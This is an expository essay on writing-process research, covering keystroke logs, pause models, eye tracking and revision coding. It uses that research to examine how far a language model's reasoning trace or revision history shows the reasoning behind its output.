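# What research on human drafting says about reading a model's revision history

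## Drafting records and the argument from record to reasoning

Writing process research is the study of how people produce texts. It began in the 1970s, when teachers started to treat planning, drafting and revising as skills and wanted to know what writers actually do. At first, researchers had writers talk aloud while they worked. Around 2000, they began to use software that records every key press. With both methods, they hoped to learn how writers think from a record of them at work.

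Many AI systems write out long working before an answer, including false starts and corrections, or take a document through several drafts. People read this material to find out how the system reached its answer. Writing researchers have been trying to make much the same inference about people for four decades, and for most of that time they have argued about when it is sound.

### One sentence, three records

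Suppose a journalist types "The council ignored", stops for two and a half seconds, deletes the last word, types "missed", deletes that straight away, and finishes with "overlooked the warning." The final text is:

> The council overlooked the warning.

A word processor that happened to save the document twice might hold this version history:

> Version 1: The council ignored
>
> Version 2: The council overlooked the warning.

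And a keystroke log of the same few seconds would look roughly like this:

```
{3120}The·council·ignored{2480}[BACK][BACK][BACK][BACK][BACK][BACK][BACK]
missed[BACK][BACK][BACK][BACK][BACK][BACK]overlooked·the·warning.
```

The sentence is invented, but its notation comes from Inputlog, a logging program from the University of Antwerp. In *Keylogging and screencasting to help investigate L2 writing processes*, Gilquin (2025) prints similar lines from English essays by French-speaking students. The numbers in curly brackets are pauses in milliseconds, each [BACK] is one press of the backspace key, and the raised dots are spaces.

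The final text leaves out the rejected words and the hesitation, which in ordinary writing amount to a lot. Gilquin compared how 38 students wrote in French, their mother tongue, and in English, for about 40 to 45 minutes each. On average, about 66% of the characters they typed in French and about 64% of those they typed in English remained in the final text.

The version history recovers "ignored". It doesn't show that the journalist stopped, or that "missed" was written and removed between two saves. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, call such histories coarse. They built a text editor with a much finer history, which saved an average of 879 states per writer for texts averaging 1,952 words. Ordinary editors can also lose states they had saved. According to *Find what's changed in a file*, a help page for Google's document software, a file's revisions may occasionally merge.

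The log records everything the journalist typed, in order, with times. Leijten and Van Waes (2020), in *Designing Keystroke Logging Research in Writing Studies*, explain that Inputlog records the start and end time of every event in milliseconds. In Microsoft Word, it also records the position of each character, the length of the document at each moment, and any copying and pasting. It logs switches to other windows as well, so a researcher can see that a writer left the essay to look something up.

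The log doesn't show why the journalist hesitated, and different causes could leave exactly the same entry. The journalist may have decided that "ignored" was unfair, since it implies that the council had read the warning, or may have worried about a letter from the council's lawyers. Or a phone may have buzzed, and a different word had come to mind by the time the journalist looked back at the screen.

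A keystroke log is a time-stamped record of every key press, deletion and cursor movement a person makes while writing. An interkey interval is the time between two consecutive key presses, usually a fraction of a second. An interval counts as a pause when it exceeds a threshold the researcher chooses, often two seconds. A revision is a change to text the writer has already written, and a burst is a stretch of text between two pauses or revisions. Gilquin separates bursts that end in a pause from bursts that end in a revision. In the journalist's sentence, the burst "The council ignored" ends in a pause and the burst "missed" ends in a revision.

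These bursts depend on the analyst's rules and are not fixed units in the writer's head. Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025), in *The KLiCKe corpus*, released a free collection of keystroke logs for around 5,000 argumentative texts by adults in the United States. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, split those logs into bursts wherever a gap exceeded 1.25 times the essay's median interval, which gave more than five million bursts in 4,992 essays, or about a thousand per essay. Gilquin's students, measured with a much longer cutoff, paused about 103 times in a French text. The tasks and writers differ, but most of the difference in counts surely comes from the definition.

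### Planning, translating, reviewing

The expectation that a log might reveal thinking comes mostly from Linda Flower and John Hayes, who proposed a model around 1980 that divides writing into three processes. Planning covers generating ideas, organising them and setting goals for the text. Translating means putting ideas into words. Reviewing covers reading what is on the page, judging it and changing it. The model also includes the writer's long-term memory and a "task environment", which includes the assignment, the audience and the text so far.

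In Flower and Hayes's model, planning, drafting and revising can each interrupt any other, and one can run inside another, whereas an older account had writers plan, then draft, then revise. A writer halfway through a sentence may notice that the previous one is wrong, go back to repair it, and find that the repair needs an idea that the original plan did not contain. One writer whom Hayes and Flower recorded had outlined an essay on abortion for teenagers. After drafting the part on economic reasons, the writer judged a later item in the outline repetitious and dropped it. This was planning in the middle of drafting, prompted by a judgement about existing text.

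The evidence for the model came from think-aloud protocols, which are transcripts of people voicing their thoughts while they do a task. One of these transcripts helps explain why researchers later studied pauses. For about 160 seconds before writing the first sentence, the writer did nothing visible except shut a door, but the transcript of that time was full of planning.

If writers can do that much planning in silence, pauses are a good place to look for it, and a computer can record pauses without anyone having to talk. Think-aloud protocols are laborious and capture only the thoughts that writers are aware of. A logger runs unnoticed in the background and can cover thousands of people. The data also suited the model, because three processes that take turns should leave a pattern in time, with long pauses for planning, quick typing for translating and deletions for reviewing.

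Zhou and colleagues' editor, IRIS, already applies that mapping, using rules from earlier keystroke research. A long pause before a burst of text counts as planning, rapid typing with few pauses counts as translating, and a segment with more than three deletions counts as reviewing. The rules divide reviewing into local revision, close to where the writer is typing, and global revision, which is further away or involves punctuation.

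The journalist's seven backspaces in a row exceed the limit of three, so the software would label the change a review, which seems right. But if someone types "The bridge is now safe", sees the mistake, and changes "now" to "not" before going on, one backspace reverses the meaning of the sentence and the rule for reviewing does not apply. A writer who has to delete and retype a long word because caps lock was on will trigger the rule without changing anything of substance. The rules are a reasonable engineering choice for a tool that has to work live, and Zhou and colleagues use them to prompt writers' own reflection, but they are a weak basis for a claim about what any one writer was thinking.

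In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes (2012) removed planning and reviewing from his model's basic processes. To revise a sentence, a writer detects a problem, plans a solution, puts the solution into language and types it. Because these steps use the same processes as any other writing, Hayes treats revision as a special use of the writing system, and treats making a written plan the same way. On this view, a deletion followed by new text comes from several processes rather than a single one called reviewing, and the log does not separate them.

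Hayes also added transcription, the physical act of writing or typing words and spelling them correctly. The early model left it out because researchers assumed that adults do it automatically, but experiments contradicted this. Adults who had to write in capitals found transcription about as burdensome as children find ordinary handwriting, and adults typed more slowly when experimenters occupied their verbal working memory. Slow typing can therefore come from the physical act of typing and from spelling, as well as from working out ideas.

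### The argument in five premises

People now read language models' revision histories in the same way. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network computes a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens so far; the software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. A model's revision history is any ordered record of earlier states of its text or of changes to it. It may be a series of edits to a file or a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. These two kinds of history are produced differently. In a reasoning trace, a model might write "ignored", remark that the word is unfair to the council, and settle on "overlooked". The remark looks like the explanation missing from the journalist's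 log, but the model produced it by predicting tokens, as it does all its text.

To get from a record like this to a claim about how a model reasoned, a reader has to assume something like the following.

1. Thinking happens where the record shows a pause.
2. Each kind of event in the record points to one kind of mental process.
3. The writer wrote down the changes that mattered, and each written change was a change of mind.
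4. The reason a writer gives for a change is the reason that produced it.
5. What holds for people's records holds for models' records.

If all five premises are true, a model's visible drafts, corrections and edits show how it reached its output. Few people would accept the premises without exceptions, and for many purposes the argument only needs them to be usually true. But someone who concludes from a single record that this writer, or this model, changed course for a particular reason is assuming that the premises hold in that case, and an average over thousands of essays does little to show that they do.

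The most natural of these assumptions is that pauses reflect thinking, and the 160 seconds of silent planning support it. But a pause may contain no thinking about the text, and writers may do important thinking while they type. Zhou and colleagues ran into the first problem when 11 creative writers used their editor over one to three weeks. One writer looked at the stretches of their own writing process marked as planning or pausing and could not tell how much was necessary and how much was procrastination.

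Researchers match the same typing event to different mental processes. In IRIS, a quick burst of typing means translating, or turning ideas into words. Gilquin instead uses bursts to find phrases that writers retrieve ready-made from memory without composing them. She scored recurring word sequences by where the pauses fell around them. "In fact" scored near the top because writers typically typed it in one go, with pauses at its edges, while "to the" scored at the bottom. Her result is plausible, though she says it needs checking against more experimental evidence. But a fast, unbroken "in fact" would count as fresh composition in IRIS and as recall in Gilquin's study, so deciding between the two readings requires evidence from outside the log.

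Researchers openly acknowledge the difficulty of matching log events to mental processes, which they call the alignment problem (unrelated to AI alignment). Leijten and Van Waes wrote in *Keystroke Logging in Writing Research* (2013) that it is often difficult to connect fine-grained logging data to the underlying cognitive processes. In 2020 they went further and said that such data always require inference. They also sorted 338 publications that cite their work on Inputlog and found that about a third were about method rather than writers.

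The premise about written changes contains two claims, and either can be false while the other is true. Writers may make changes that never reach the page. Hayes notes that people who think aloud often produce more language than they write down, so they are editing sentences before a logger can record anything. A written change may also involve no change of mind. When 14 creative writers tried an early version of IRIS, the software marked one writer's first switch from drafting to revising at the fourth saved state, but the writer clearly remembered it as a typo.

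Another writer in the longer study looked at a graph full of small edits and decided that it showed trying out words to see how the next sentence might begin, more than editing. This third possibility is perhaps the most interesting one for reading a model's revision history. The discarded word was something like a sketch, never a view the writer held and then gave up.

A keystroke log contains no reasons for a writer's changes. To learn them, researchers have to ask the writer, during the work or afterwards, and then decide how far to believe the answer. Gilquin describes this problem in studies that asked language learners how they use dictionaries. Many could not recall ever failing to find what they wanted, and one critic asked whether such people were reporting what they do, what they think they do, or what they think they ought to do. Looking up a word is also far simpler than choosing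 one. With a reasoning trace, it is more tempting to skip the question of how far to believe the stated reason, because it appears in the same text as the change and nobody has to run an interview.

The last premise extends the others from people to models. Here, words like "thinking" and "mental process" loosely mean whatever internal computation determined the text, so the argument does not depend on whether a model has a mind. Even with this loose reading, the premise is a large assumption. A person can think for a minute without writing anything, then type the result. A language model that writes a trace takes each token it has written as input for the next, so its record is also part of the computation. That might make a model's trace more revealing than a person's log, or less revealing if the network's internal computation determines the result and the text only follows it.

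Someone who rejects the comparison between human drafting and a model's revision history can't use human drafting as evidence that a model's trace is reliable, or the failures of human logs as evidence that it isn't. The human research would still be useful because it identifies particular ways a record can differ from the reasoning behind it, and experimenters can test for each one directly in models.

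### Provenance and reasoning

Much of the confidence people place in drafting records comes from how well they show provenance, which is who produced a text and in what order. The premises above are needed only when the records are used to infer the reasoning behind the text, or why it came out as it did.

A good log is a nearly complete record of order and wording. Mikhaylovskiy replayed the KLiCKe logs key by key and could rebuild the writing session exactly for 4,781 of the 4,992 essays, about 96%. But Leijten and Van Waes warn that Inputlog's replay function is not fully reliable, and they advise researchers who depend on it to run a screen recorder as well. Still, the log will show the journalist's editor whether "ignored" was ever in the draft.

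A surprising amount of research needs only the drafting record. Mikhaylovskiy followed 612 essays of similar length through the writing session and measured how closely related in meaning words were at given distances from each other. At 20% of the way through, words 32 to 63 positions apart were less related than chance would predict. By 60%, they were more related than chance would predict, and they remained so. This finding describes how essays take shape over time, and it would hold whatever the writers were thinking. Mikhaylovskiy also warns that log events do not uniquely identify mental activities, because reviewing may change nothing on the page and a pause may accompany several different processes.

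It is harder to establish who did the typing, since a log records keystrokes but doesn't identify the typist. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, separates the question of who typed a text from whether the typist was composing or copying it. Condrey, who works for a verification company, reports forging typing rhythms well enough to get past five identity classifiers at least 99.8% of the time, and argues that the timing of real composition is much harder to fake. Both questions are about provenance. A teacher who learns that a student composed an essay at the keyboard knows that the work is the student's own, but still doesn't know why the student dropped the second argument.

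A company that stores every token its model produces, in order, has a record at least as good as the journalist's log. An auditor can use it to establish that the model wrote "ignored", then a remark about fairness, then "overlooked". But the record does not include the computation that produced those tokens, which determines whether the model dropped "ignored" because it was unfair.

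## What a pause in writing shows

The journalist stopped for two and a half seconds before deleting "ignored", and a reader would naturally assume that the thinking happened then. Writing researchers long assumed something similar. In what they call the serial account, a writer plans each stretch of text during a pause and then types it, so a long pause should mean a lot of planning.

### The case for the serial account

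Ann Matsuhashi, who timed writers' pauses around 1980, wrote that pauses "offer observable clues to the covert cognition processes which contribute to discourse production". Cislaru, Doquet and Olive (2025) quote this line in a review of pause research in *Operating Units in Written Language Performance*. Matsuhashi inferred what a writer was planning or deciding from the length of each pause and its place in the text. In *What Can L2 Writers' Pausing Behavior Tell Us*, Barkaoui (2019) similarly described the pauses of second-language (L2) writers as measurable cues to when, where and for how long the writers stop to plan or revise.

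The best evidence for this view is where pauses fall. Åsa Wengelin and others found that the interval between two keys is longest on average before a new sentence, shorter before a word mid-sentence, and shortest inside a word. Even critics of the serial account accept this, including Roeser and Torrance (2026) in *Flow in mind, flow in fingers*. In *Prosodic Boundaries in Writing*, Fuchs and Krivokapić (2016) had people type an email to a close friend and found that intervals were shortest at ordinary gaps between words, longer at commas, and longest at full stops. Pauses also vary within sentences. In *Pause time patterns in writing narrative and expository texts*, van Hell, Verhoeven and van Beijsterveldt (2008) report that fourth-grade children and adults both paused longest before main clauses, less before coordinate clauses (joined on by a word like "and"), and least before subordinate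 clauses (opening with a word like "because").

The serial account explains this order easily. Before starting a new sentence, a writer needs a point, a grammatical structure, a first word and its spelling. Halfway through the sentence, the writer has settled the point and much of the structure, so there is less left to do and the pause is shorter.

Medimorec and Risko (2017), in *Pauses in written composition*, compared people's pauses with the words they wrote. They logged 101 undergraduates typing either a story about a memorable day or an argument about phones in schools. Pauses were most frequent between paragraphs, less frequent between sentences and least frequent between words. Students who paused more between words also used rarer words, and those who paused more often for one to two seconds between sentences wrote longer sentences. Both relationships held after Medimorec and Risko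 controlled for typing speed and the kind of essay. These correlations are what one would expect if people choose words when they pause between words and work out syntax when they pause between sentences.

### Sentences that start without a pause

All these findings concern averages or rates, which can hide how often writers don't pause at all. In the essays Medimorec and Risko studied, 71% of the intervals before a new sentence lasted less than a second. Chukharev, Roeser and Torrance (2025), in *Lookback supports semi-parallel, just-in-time processing in second language written composition*, compare this with the time similar people take to start typing the name of a familiar object in a picture, a much easier task that takes them longer than a second on average.

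In *Typing in tandem*, Roeser, Conijn and colleagues (2025) examined the problem in six sets of keystroke logs. The writers were Norwegian sixth-graders, Norwegian teenagers with and without reading difficulties, Dutch secondary school students, and university students in Britain, Belgium and the United States. Most wrote in their first language. The Belgian students simplified company reports in English, which was not their first language, and the American students wrote one essay in English and one in Spanish.

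In every group, many intervals before words and even before sentences were too short for the writer to have planned the next piece of text in that time. Roeser and Torrance estimate that around half were this short, lasting about 150 milliseconds. By comparison, people take roughly a second to begin typing a single noun from a prompt.

To press the first key of "councillors", a writer must have chosen the word, retrieved at least the start of its spelling and prepared a finger movement. The finger movement alone takes about 150 milliseconds. When the whole pause before the keypress is that short, the writer must have done the rest earlier, while the log showed only typing. Roeser and colleagues conclude that people by default plan the next piece of text while they type the current one, which is called the parallel account.

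The comparison with picture naming is a little unfair, because the one-second figure includes the time to recognise the picture, and a writer in mid-argument has context to help find the next word. But an interval of 150 milliseconds leaves almost no time for anything except moving the finger, so the conclusion would hold even if one second greatly overstates the time a writer needs to find a word.

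A better objection is that the writer may have planned several words, or even two sentences, during an earlier pause and then typed them from memory. The serial account always allowed for some of this, since a burst usually contains more than one word, so short intervals before words are weak evidence against it. Short intervals before sentences are stronger evidence, because the writer would have to remember one planned sentence while typing another, and sentences averaged about 21 words in the English essays that Chukharev and colleagues collected.

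People don't usually seem to plan that far ahead. In *Advance planning in written and spoken sentence production* (Roeser, Torrance and Baguley, 2019), people describing pictures started later when the sentence opened with a joint subject, as in "The boy and the dog moved above the kite", than when it opened with "The boy moved". This suggests that they prepared roughly the first phrase before starting and left much of the rest for later.

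### One kind of interval or two

Roeser and colleagues turned the two accounts into statistical models. Write `t` for an interkey interval and `L` for its location, which can be inside a word, before a word or before a sentence. The main models use the logarithm of `t`, because a difference of 50 milliseconds means much more between two quick keystrokes than between two pauses of five seconds. Leaving out the terms for individual writers, the serial account becomes a single distribution at each location:

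```
log t ~ Normal(μ[L], σ[L]²)
```

In this model, intervals before sentences can be longer and more variable than intervals before words, but all the intervals before sentences come from one bell curve on the log scale. The parallel account becomes a mixture of two:

```
log t ~ (1 − θ[L]) × Normal(β, σ²)  +  θ[L] × Normal(β + δ[L], τ[L]²)

with δ[L] > 0
```

The next piece of text is ready with probability `1 − θ`, and the interval then reflects only the time to move a finger, which `β` sets. Otherwise, the interval comes from a slower distribution, shifted by `δ`. The mixing probability `θ` is the share of intervals at that location that are hesitations.

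Roeser and colleagues scored each model on how well it predicted intervals they had held back from the fitting, so that a model couldn't score best merely by having more parameters. The mixture scored best in all six datasets, by 18 to 40 times the standard error of the difference. *Modelling writing hesitations in text writing as finite mixture process* (Roeser, 2023), an earlier working analysis of the same material, used simulated intervals to test whether a mixture always scores best. The mixture did far better when two processes had generated the intervals and slightly worse when only one had.

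The intervals at a given location come in two kinds, but that alone doesn't establish parallel planning. Someone who planned ten words in one pause and then typed them out would also produce two kinds of interval before words. The argument for parallel planning also depends on how short the short intervals are, especially before sentences, and on experiments that interfere with planning directly.

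The share of fluent sentence starts also depends on how the model defines fluency. Chukharev and colleagues assumed that fluent intervals are equally long at every location, about 153 milliseconds on average, and found that 39 American students writing in English started 47% of their words and 22% of their sentences without hesitating. Roeser's working analysis used essentially the same essays but let fluent intervals be slower at the start of a sentence. Fluent intervals there averaged 240 milliseconds, and about half of the sentence starts counted as fluent. Even 240 milliseconds is far too little time to plan a sentence, but neither 22% nor 50% can be taken as the proportion of sentences that people plan in advance.

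### What averages and thresholds hide

Here are three invented writers, with ten intervals each before words.

| Writer | Intervals in milliseconds | Mean | Pauses over two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | five of 150, five of 1,000 | 575 | 0 |
| Ben | eight of 150, two of 2,275 | 575 | 2 |
| Cara | ten of 575 | 575 | 0 |

Ana hesitates often but briefly, Ben hesitates rarely but for longer, and Cara types slowly without hesitating. All three have a mean interval of 575 milliseconds, so comparing their means would show no difference, even though none of Ana's or Ben's intervals are close to that length. Given enough data, a mixture model would estimate a hesitation probability of about 0.5 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, and would treat Cara's 575 milliseconds as ordinary typing.

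A two-second threshold creates a different problem, because it catches both of Ben's hesitations and none of Ana's, though each of Ana's lasts nearly seven times as long as her normal interval. Suppose a fourth writer, Dev, hunts for every letter and normally takes 1.5 seconds per key. Whenever a letter takes Dev half a second longer than usual to find, the software records a pause, even if Dev had the whole sentence in mind before starting it. For the same reason, a fixed threshold can make the consistently slower typing of people with dyslexia look like more frequent stops to think.

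The students in Chukharev and colleagues' study were more like Ana. In English, their hesitations averaged 433 milliseconds before a word and 1,366 before a sentence, so a two-second threshold would miss most of them in both places. In Spanish, the averages rose to 703 and 1,912, and more of the hesitations would exceed the threshold. The students hesitated both more often and for longer in Spanish, so a count of pauses would not separate the two changes.

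Researchers have set the shortest gap that counts as a pause at anywhere from a quarter of a second to ten seconds, and the choice can affect the result. Medimorec and Risko counted pauses in three bands: 300 to 999 milliseconds, one to two seconds, and over two seconds. Between words, the argumentative essays had more pauses than the stories in all three bands. Between sentences, the only sign of a difference was a marginal one in the shortest band.

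A threshold based on each writer's own typing speed, like the one Mikhaylovskiy applied to the KLiCKe essays, would help with Dev, but it would still misclassify some intervals because finger movements and pauses for thought overlap in length. An interval of 300 milliseconds might be a slow finger movement or a brief search for a word, and even a well-fitted mixture model can only estimate the probability of each.

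### Why a longer pause need not mean more planning

On the serial account, the time before a keystroke is a sum. The writer works out the idea, then finds the word, then its spelling, then moves a finger, and the interval is the total of the four. If planning overlaps with typing, the sum no longer holds. Simplifying what Roeser and Torrance describe in words, the interval before the next word is

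```
t = max(m, p − e)
```

where `m` is the time to move a finger, `p` is the time the next word takes to prepare, and `e` is how much of that preparation the writer has done by the time of the last keystroke.

Suppose a writer presses a key every 150 milliseconds. The writer needs 900 milliseconds to prepare the next word and starts when typing the first letter of the current one. If the current word is "government", the writer reaches the space bar after 1,500 milliseconds. The next word is ready by then, so its first letter follows after the usual 150 milliseconds. If the current word is "law", the writer reaches the space bar after 450 milliseconds, and the next word needs another 450 to be ready. The logged pause is longer after "law", although the writer did the same amount of planning both times.

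Now make the next word harder, so that it takes 300 milliseconds longer to prepare. After "government" the log is unchanged. After "law" the interval grows from 450 to 750. The pause measures only the planning left over when the typing ran out, and a writer can do a great deal of planning that leaves no pause at all. (A language model may likewise settle on an answer before writing any of it.)

Roeser and Torrance call this non-additivity, and it affects where pauses occur as well as how long they last. A writer who struggles to spell one word may have less opportunity to prepare the next, and the resulting pause can come after the difficult word. Roeser, Aros Muñoz and Torrance (2026) tested this in three experiments, which they presented as a conference poster. People typed descriptions of pictures, such as "The broccoli and the clown are above the pipe", in which the first noun was sometimes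 hard to spell.

They measured spelling difficulty by how much people disagree about a spelling. If a share `p` of people uses each spelling, the score is

```
H = Σ p × log2(1/p)
```

which is zero when everyone agrees. Of 75 people who named a picture as a raccoon, 41 typed "raccoon", 30 typed "racoon" and four typed something else, which gives a score of 1.31. Anything above 0.5 counted as difficult.

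In the first experiment, with 56 participants, people hesitated more before, during and immediately after the first noun when it was difficult. The hesitations afterwards suggest that people started looking for "clown" before they finished "broccoli", since otherwise the spelling of "broccoli" should no longer have mattered. They might instead have been checking what they had just typed. But in the second experiment, with 80 participants, leaving out the second "the", which gave people less typing during which to find the next word, also increased hesitations after the first noun when that noun was hard to spell or too short to allow much planning. The third experiment, with 96 participants, used spoken sentences that sometimes gave away the second noun in advance, and its results linked the hesitations to retrieving that noun.

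A writer can therefore pause after "broccoli" because spelling it delayed finding the word "clown". Participants wrote only short descriptions of pictures, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in an essay. They do answer much of the objection about stored plans, at least for words, because a writer who had planned both nouns before starting would not still have needed to find the second.

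### Rereading

Keystroke logs don't record where a writer is looking. Chukharev and colleagues used an eye tracker with the same 39 students, and their software matched each point of gaze to the word on the screen at that moment. The students had up to 40 minutes for each essay. The researchers counted a "lookback" when a student's eyes rested at least twice on earlier text between two keystrokes, unless the student then edited something.

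In English, the students looked back before about one sentence in three and one mid-sentence word in 24. A lookback before a sentence lasted 1.9 seconds on average and covered about nine words. Looking back could therefore take up nearly all of a two-second pause, but the log would show only an empty interval. In Spanish, they looked back before about one word in nine, but hardly more often before sentences than in English.

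Most lookbacks probably don't involve careful rereading. In an earlier study, Torrance and others found that writers looked back before 45% of sentences, but only 29% of those lookbacks included three forward eye movements in a row, a fairly weak test of sustained reading. More often, the writers' eyes jumped between separate words.

Chukharev and colleagues think these glances help writers remember what they were going to say. Someone who has struggled with a word may forget the next point, glance at a few words in the last sentence, and remember it. In that case, the writer did some of the thinking behind the new sentence before the pause, and spent the pause recalling it. The researchers admit that a search for errors that found none would look the same in their data. They also didn't test whether the words people looked at were related to what they typed next.

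Roeser's working analysis offers a little evidence on this from a dataset in which students wrote some of their texts with the letters masked, so that they couldn't read their own words. They hesitated before 69% of sentences whether or not they could see the text. Their hesitations were, if anything, longer when they couldn't, although the statistical evidence for the difference was weak. If rereading merely used up time, hiding the text should have shortened the hesitations.

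### What remains of the link between pauses and planning

The serial account is wrong that planning waits for a pause, but the pattern that made it attractive is real. These are Chukharev and colleagues' estimates of how often the students hesitated and for how long, at each location:

| Location | Hesitated, English | Average length | Hesitated, Spanish | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a sentence | 78% | 1,366 ms | 94% | 1,912 ms |
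| Before a word | 53% | 433 ms | 88% | 703 ms |
| Within a word | 8% | 271 ms | 20% | 370 ms |

Hesitations become more common and longer as the unit ahead gets larger. The parallel account can explain this too, since a new sentence needs more preparation than a new word and the writer is less likely to have it ready in time. The Spanish columns also suggest that the serial account describes some writing fairly well, because a student who hesitates before 88% of words is not planning much in parallel.

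The pattern is less regular across all six datasets. Pauses before sentences were usually longer than pauses before words, but they were clearly more frequent in only two datasets. What a pause can show also depends on its location. Ivaska, Toropainen and Lahtinen (2025), in *Pauses during a writing process in two typologically different languages*, compared native writers and learners of Finnish and Swedish, and found that pauses within words varied with proficiency, while pauses between words showed no clear pattern.

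Averages like these are useful for analyzing a lot of data, such as when researchers classify whole stretches of a log, but much less useful for interpreting a single hesitation. On average, each English essay contained 29 sentence starts, 676 word starts and 3,403 intervals within or at the end of a word, not counting those that led to an edit. Multiplying by the percentages in the table gives roughly 23 hesitations before sentences, 358 before words and 272 within them. Sentence starts have by far the highest rate of hesitation, but account for only about 3% of all hesitations. Most of the other hesitations are short, and many presumably have more to do with spelling or finding a word than with deciding what to say.

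Most of these figures don't cover the journalist's pause, because it came before a deletion, and the mixture models and the eye-tracking analysis both left out intervals that ended in an edit. According to Cislaru and colleagues, pauses before revisions take up about 45 to 50% of all pause time and tend to be longer before a change of meaning than before a spelling correction. It is therefore a reasonable guess that the journalist was reconsidering the word "ignored", but 2,480 milliseconds is also long enough to reread the previous sentence or recover a forgotten point.

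## Telling planning, drafting, editing and copying apart from a log

The journalist's pause could have held several kinds of thinking, and the deletion after it is also ambiguous. The second premise is that each kind of event in a record points to one kind of mental process. If that were true, a reader could go through a log and mark the planning, drafting and editing.

Here is an invented line from a student's essay about whether museums should charge for entry:

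```
The·principle[BACK][BACK]al·objection·is·cost.
```

The student typed "principle", deleted two letters and made it "principal". Perhaps the student knew the right spelling but typed the wrong ending by accident. Perhaps the student had confused the two words and noticed. Or perhaps the student was about to write "The principle of free access matters more than money", switched to an argument about cost, and reused the first letters of the word.

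All three explanations fit the same keystrokes in the same order. Timing might help a little, since dropping an argument probably takes longer than fixing a slip. But a student who had doubted the argument since the previous sentence could make the change at once.

One process can also produce several kinds of event. A student who gives up an argument may delete a paragraph, insert "not" into an earlier sentence, or start a new point and leave the old one unfinished. A search for deletions would find only the first.

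### The alignment problem

Baaijen (2012), in the University of Groningen doctoral thesis *The development of understanding through writing*, calls this alignment problem, mentioned in the opening section, the fundamental issue in using keystrokes as indicators of thought. The chapter on logs, also published as an article with Galbraith and de Glopper, points out that a raw log contains only filled time, when the writer is pressing keys, and empty time, when the writer is not. To identify planning or revising in a log, a researcher needs a theory of how people write.

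Galbraith, Baaijen and colleagues (2019) find in *Aligning keystrokes with cognitive processes in writing* that bursts and revisions, like pauses, are ambiguous. A burst may be the first wording of a thought or an attempt to improve an earlier wording, and a revision may be a near-automatic correction or a deliberate change of content.

Schilperoord, an earlier pause researcher, was more pessimistic. In 2001 he suggested that when writing involves intensive problem-solving and massive editing, it may "prove impossible to relate pause data to ongoing processes". If he was right, logs are least informative about difficult writing, where people most want to know what the writer was thinking.

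Baaijen uses a think-aloud transcript that Kaufer, Hayes and Flower published in 1986 to show how much a single event can contain. The chapter works out what a keystroke log of the sentence in the transcript would have looked like. In that log, the writer types "The best thing about it is that", pauses, types "it allows me the opportunity to", pauses again, replaces "the opportunity to" with "to use", pauses once more and finishes the sentence.

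In the transcript, the writer makes ten separate remarks during the second of those pauses. The writer decides to say something about ideas, tries three continuations aloud and rejects them, complains, rereads part of the sentence and tries out "to use". In Flower and Hayes's terms, this one pause includes planning, translating and reviewing. Talking aloud may have lengthened the pause, but it seems unlikely to have produced all of that variety.

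Baaijen's data suggest that this case isn't an isolated one. Across 80 writers, those who paused longer between sentences tended to produce shorter bursts (a correlation of −0.41), although one might expect a longer pause to prepare more text. They also tended to end a larger share of their bursts in a pause rather than a revision (a correlation of 0.52). Baaijen attributes this to writers polishing sentences in their heads before typing them. If so, some of the reviewing happened in pauses that a simple reading of the log would count as planning.

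Within a single person's log, pause length was an even weaker predictor of what came next. For 96% of the writers, the length of the pause before a sentence had no significant relationship with the length of the burst that followed. An article written in half an hour contains few sentences, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship, but a strong one should have shown up more often.

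### Sorting a log before measuring it

In the thesis, Baaijen proposes sorting log data before measuring it, so that each measure covers a less mixed set of events. The 80 participants had five minutes to plan and 30 minutes to write an article for the university newspaper about people's dependence on computers and the internet.

One in five writers stopped drafting to type a plan. Inputlog coded each press of Enter in these plans as a paragraph boundary, so anyone relying on its output would have counted pauses between list items as pauses before paragraphs. Baaijen separated the plans from the drafting, along with titles and the revisions that 65% of the writers made after reaching their last paragraph.

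Baaijen also needed a rule for typing slips and followed normal practice in the field, ignoring a deletion if it corrected an error within a word, left the word otherwise unchanged, and did not lead to a break of more than two seconds. This rule would probably exclude the student's change to "principal". Losing it is reasonable in a study of 80 writers, because slips are extremely common and would otherwise swamp the other revisions. But the rule might discard the one event that matters to someone trying to find out why this student argued from cost.

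After sorting, Baaijen found that different kinds of burst had different lengths:

| How the burst began | How it ended | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| After a pause | In a pause | 5.87 |
| After a revision | In a pause | 5.58 |
| After a pause | In a revision | 4.43 |
| After a revision | In a revision | 4.65 |
| As an insertion into earlier text | Any way | 2.22 |

Bursts that end in a revision are shorter, which fits the idea that the writer broke them off. But the figure of 5.58 includes some bursts that only replaced text the writer had already written, and these averaged just 1.70 words. The older classification sorts bursts only by how they end, so it would group these small repairs with new composition. Separating the two kinds clearly improves the averages, though it doesn't show what a particular two-word burst was for.

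Baaijen also looked for measures that rose and fell together across writers, and found three fairly reliable groups. In the thesis, Baaijen interprets them as planned sentence production, revision within sentences, and revision of the text's overall structure. Galbraith and Baaijen later reported that combined measures like these are systematically related to the quality of the text and to how much the writer's understanding develops.

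The names are still partly interpretation. For example, "planned sentence production" refers to a combination of long pauses at sentence and clause boundaries, very long pauses between words, and short bursts of typing. A writer who shows this pattern may be planning carefully or may be stuck.

The same pattern can also work better for some writers than for others. Baaijen used a questionnaire to separate people who adapt themselves to an audience from people who mostly follow their own dispositions. The first group wrote better texts when they worked from beginning to end. The second group wrote their best texts when they moved around more, provided they also showed the pattern of planned sentences. A reader who took jumping around as a sign of confusion, or of careful thought, would therefore be wrong about some of these writers.

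### Copying, drafting and editing as whole tasks

Logs are much better at showing what kind of task someone was doing over a whole session. Deane, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, compared three tasks at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. They logged 463 eighth-grade students retyping an article, drafting an essay, and editing that essay in a later session. The logs differed strikingly:

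| | Copying | Drafting | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | Relatively slow | Relatively fluent | Very little |
| Pauses | Few long ones, except between words | Longer at the start of words and sentences | Very long before jumping to another place |
| Changes | Only close to where the student was typing | Much backspacing, some jumps within the latest sentence | Edits at scattered places in the text |

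Copying was slower than composing, presumably because the students kept having to find their place in the article and couldn't avoid words that were awkward to type, as they could in their own essays.

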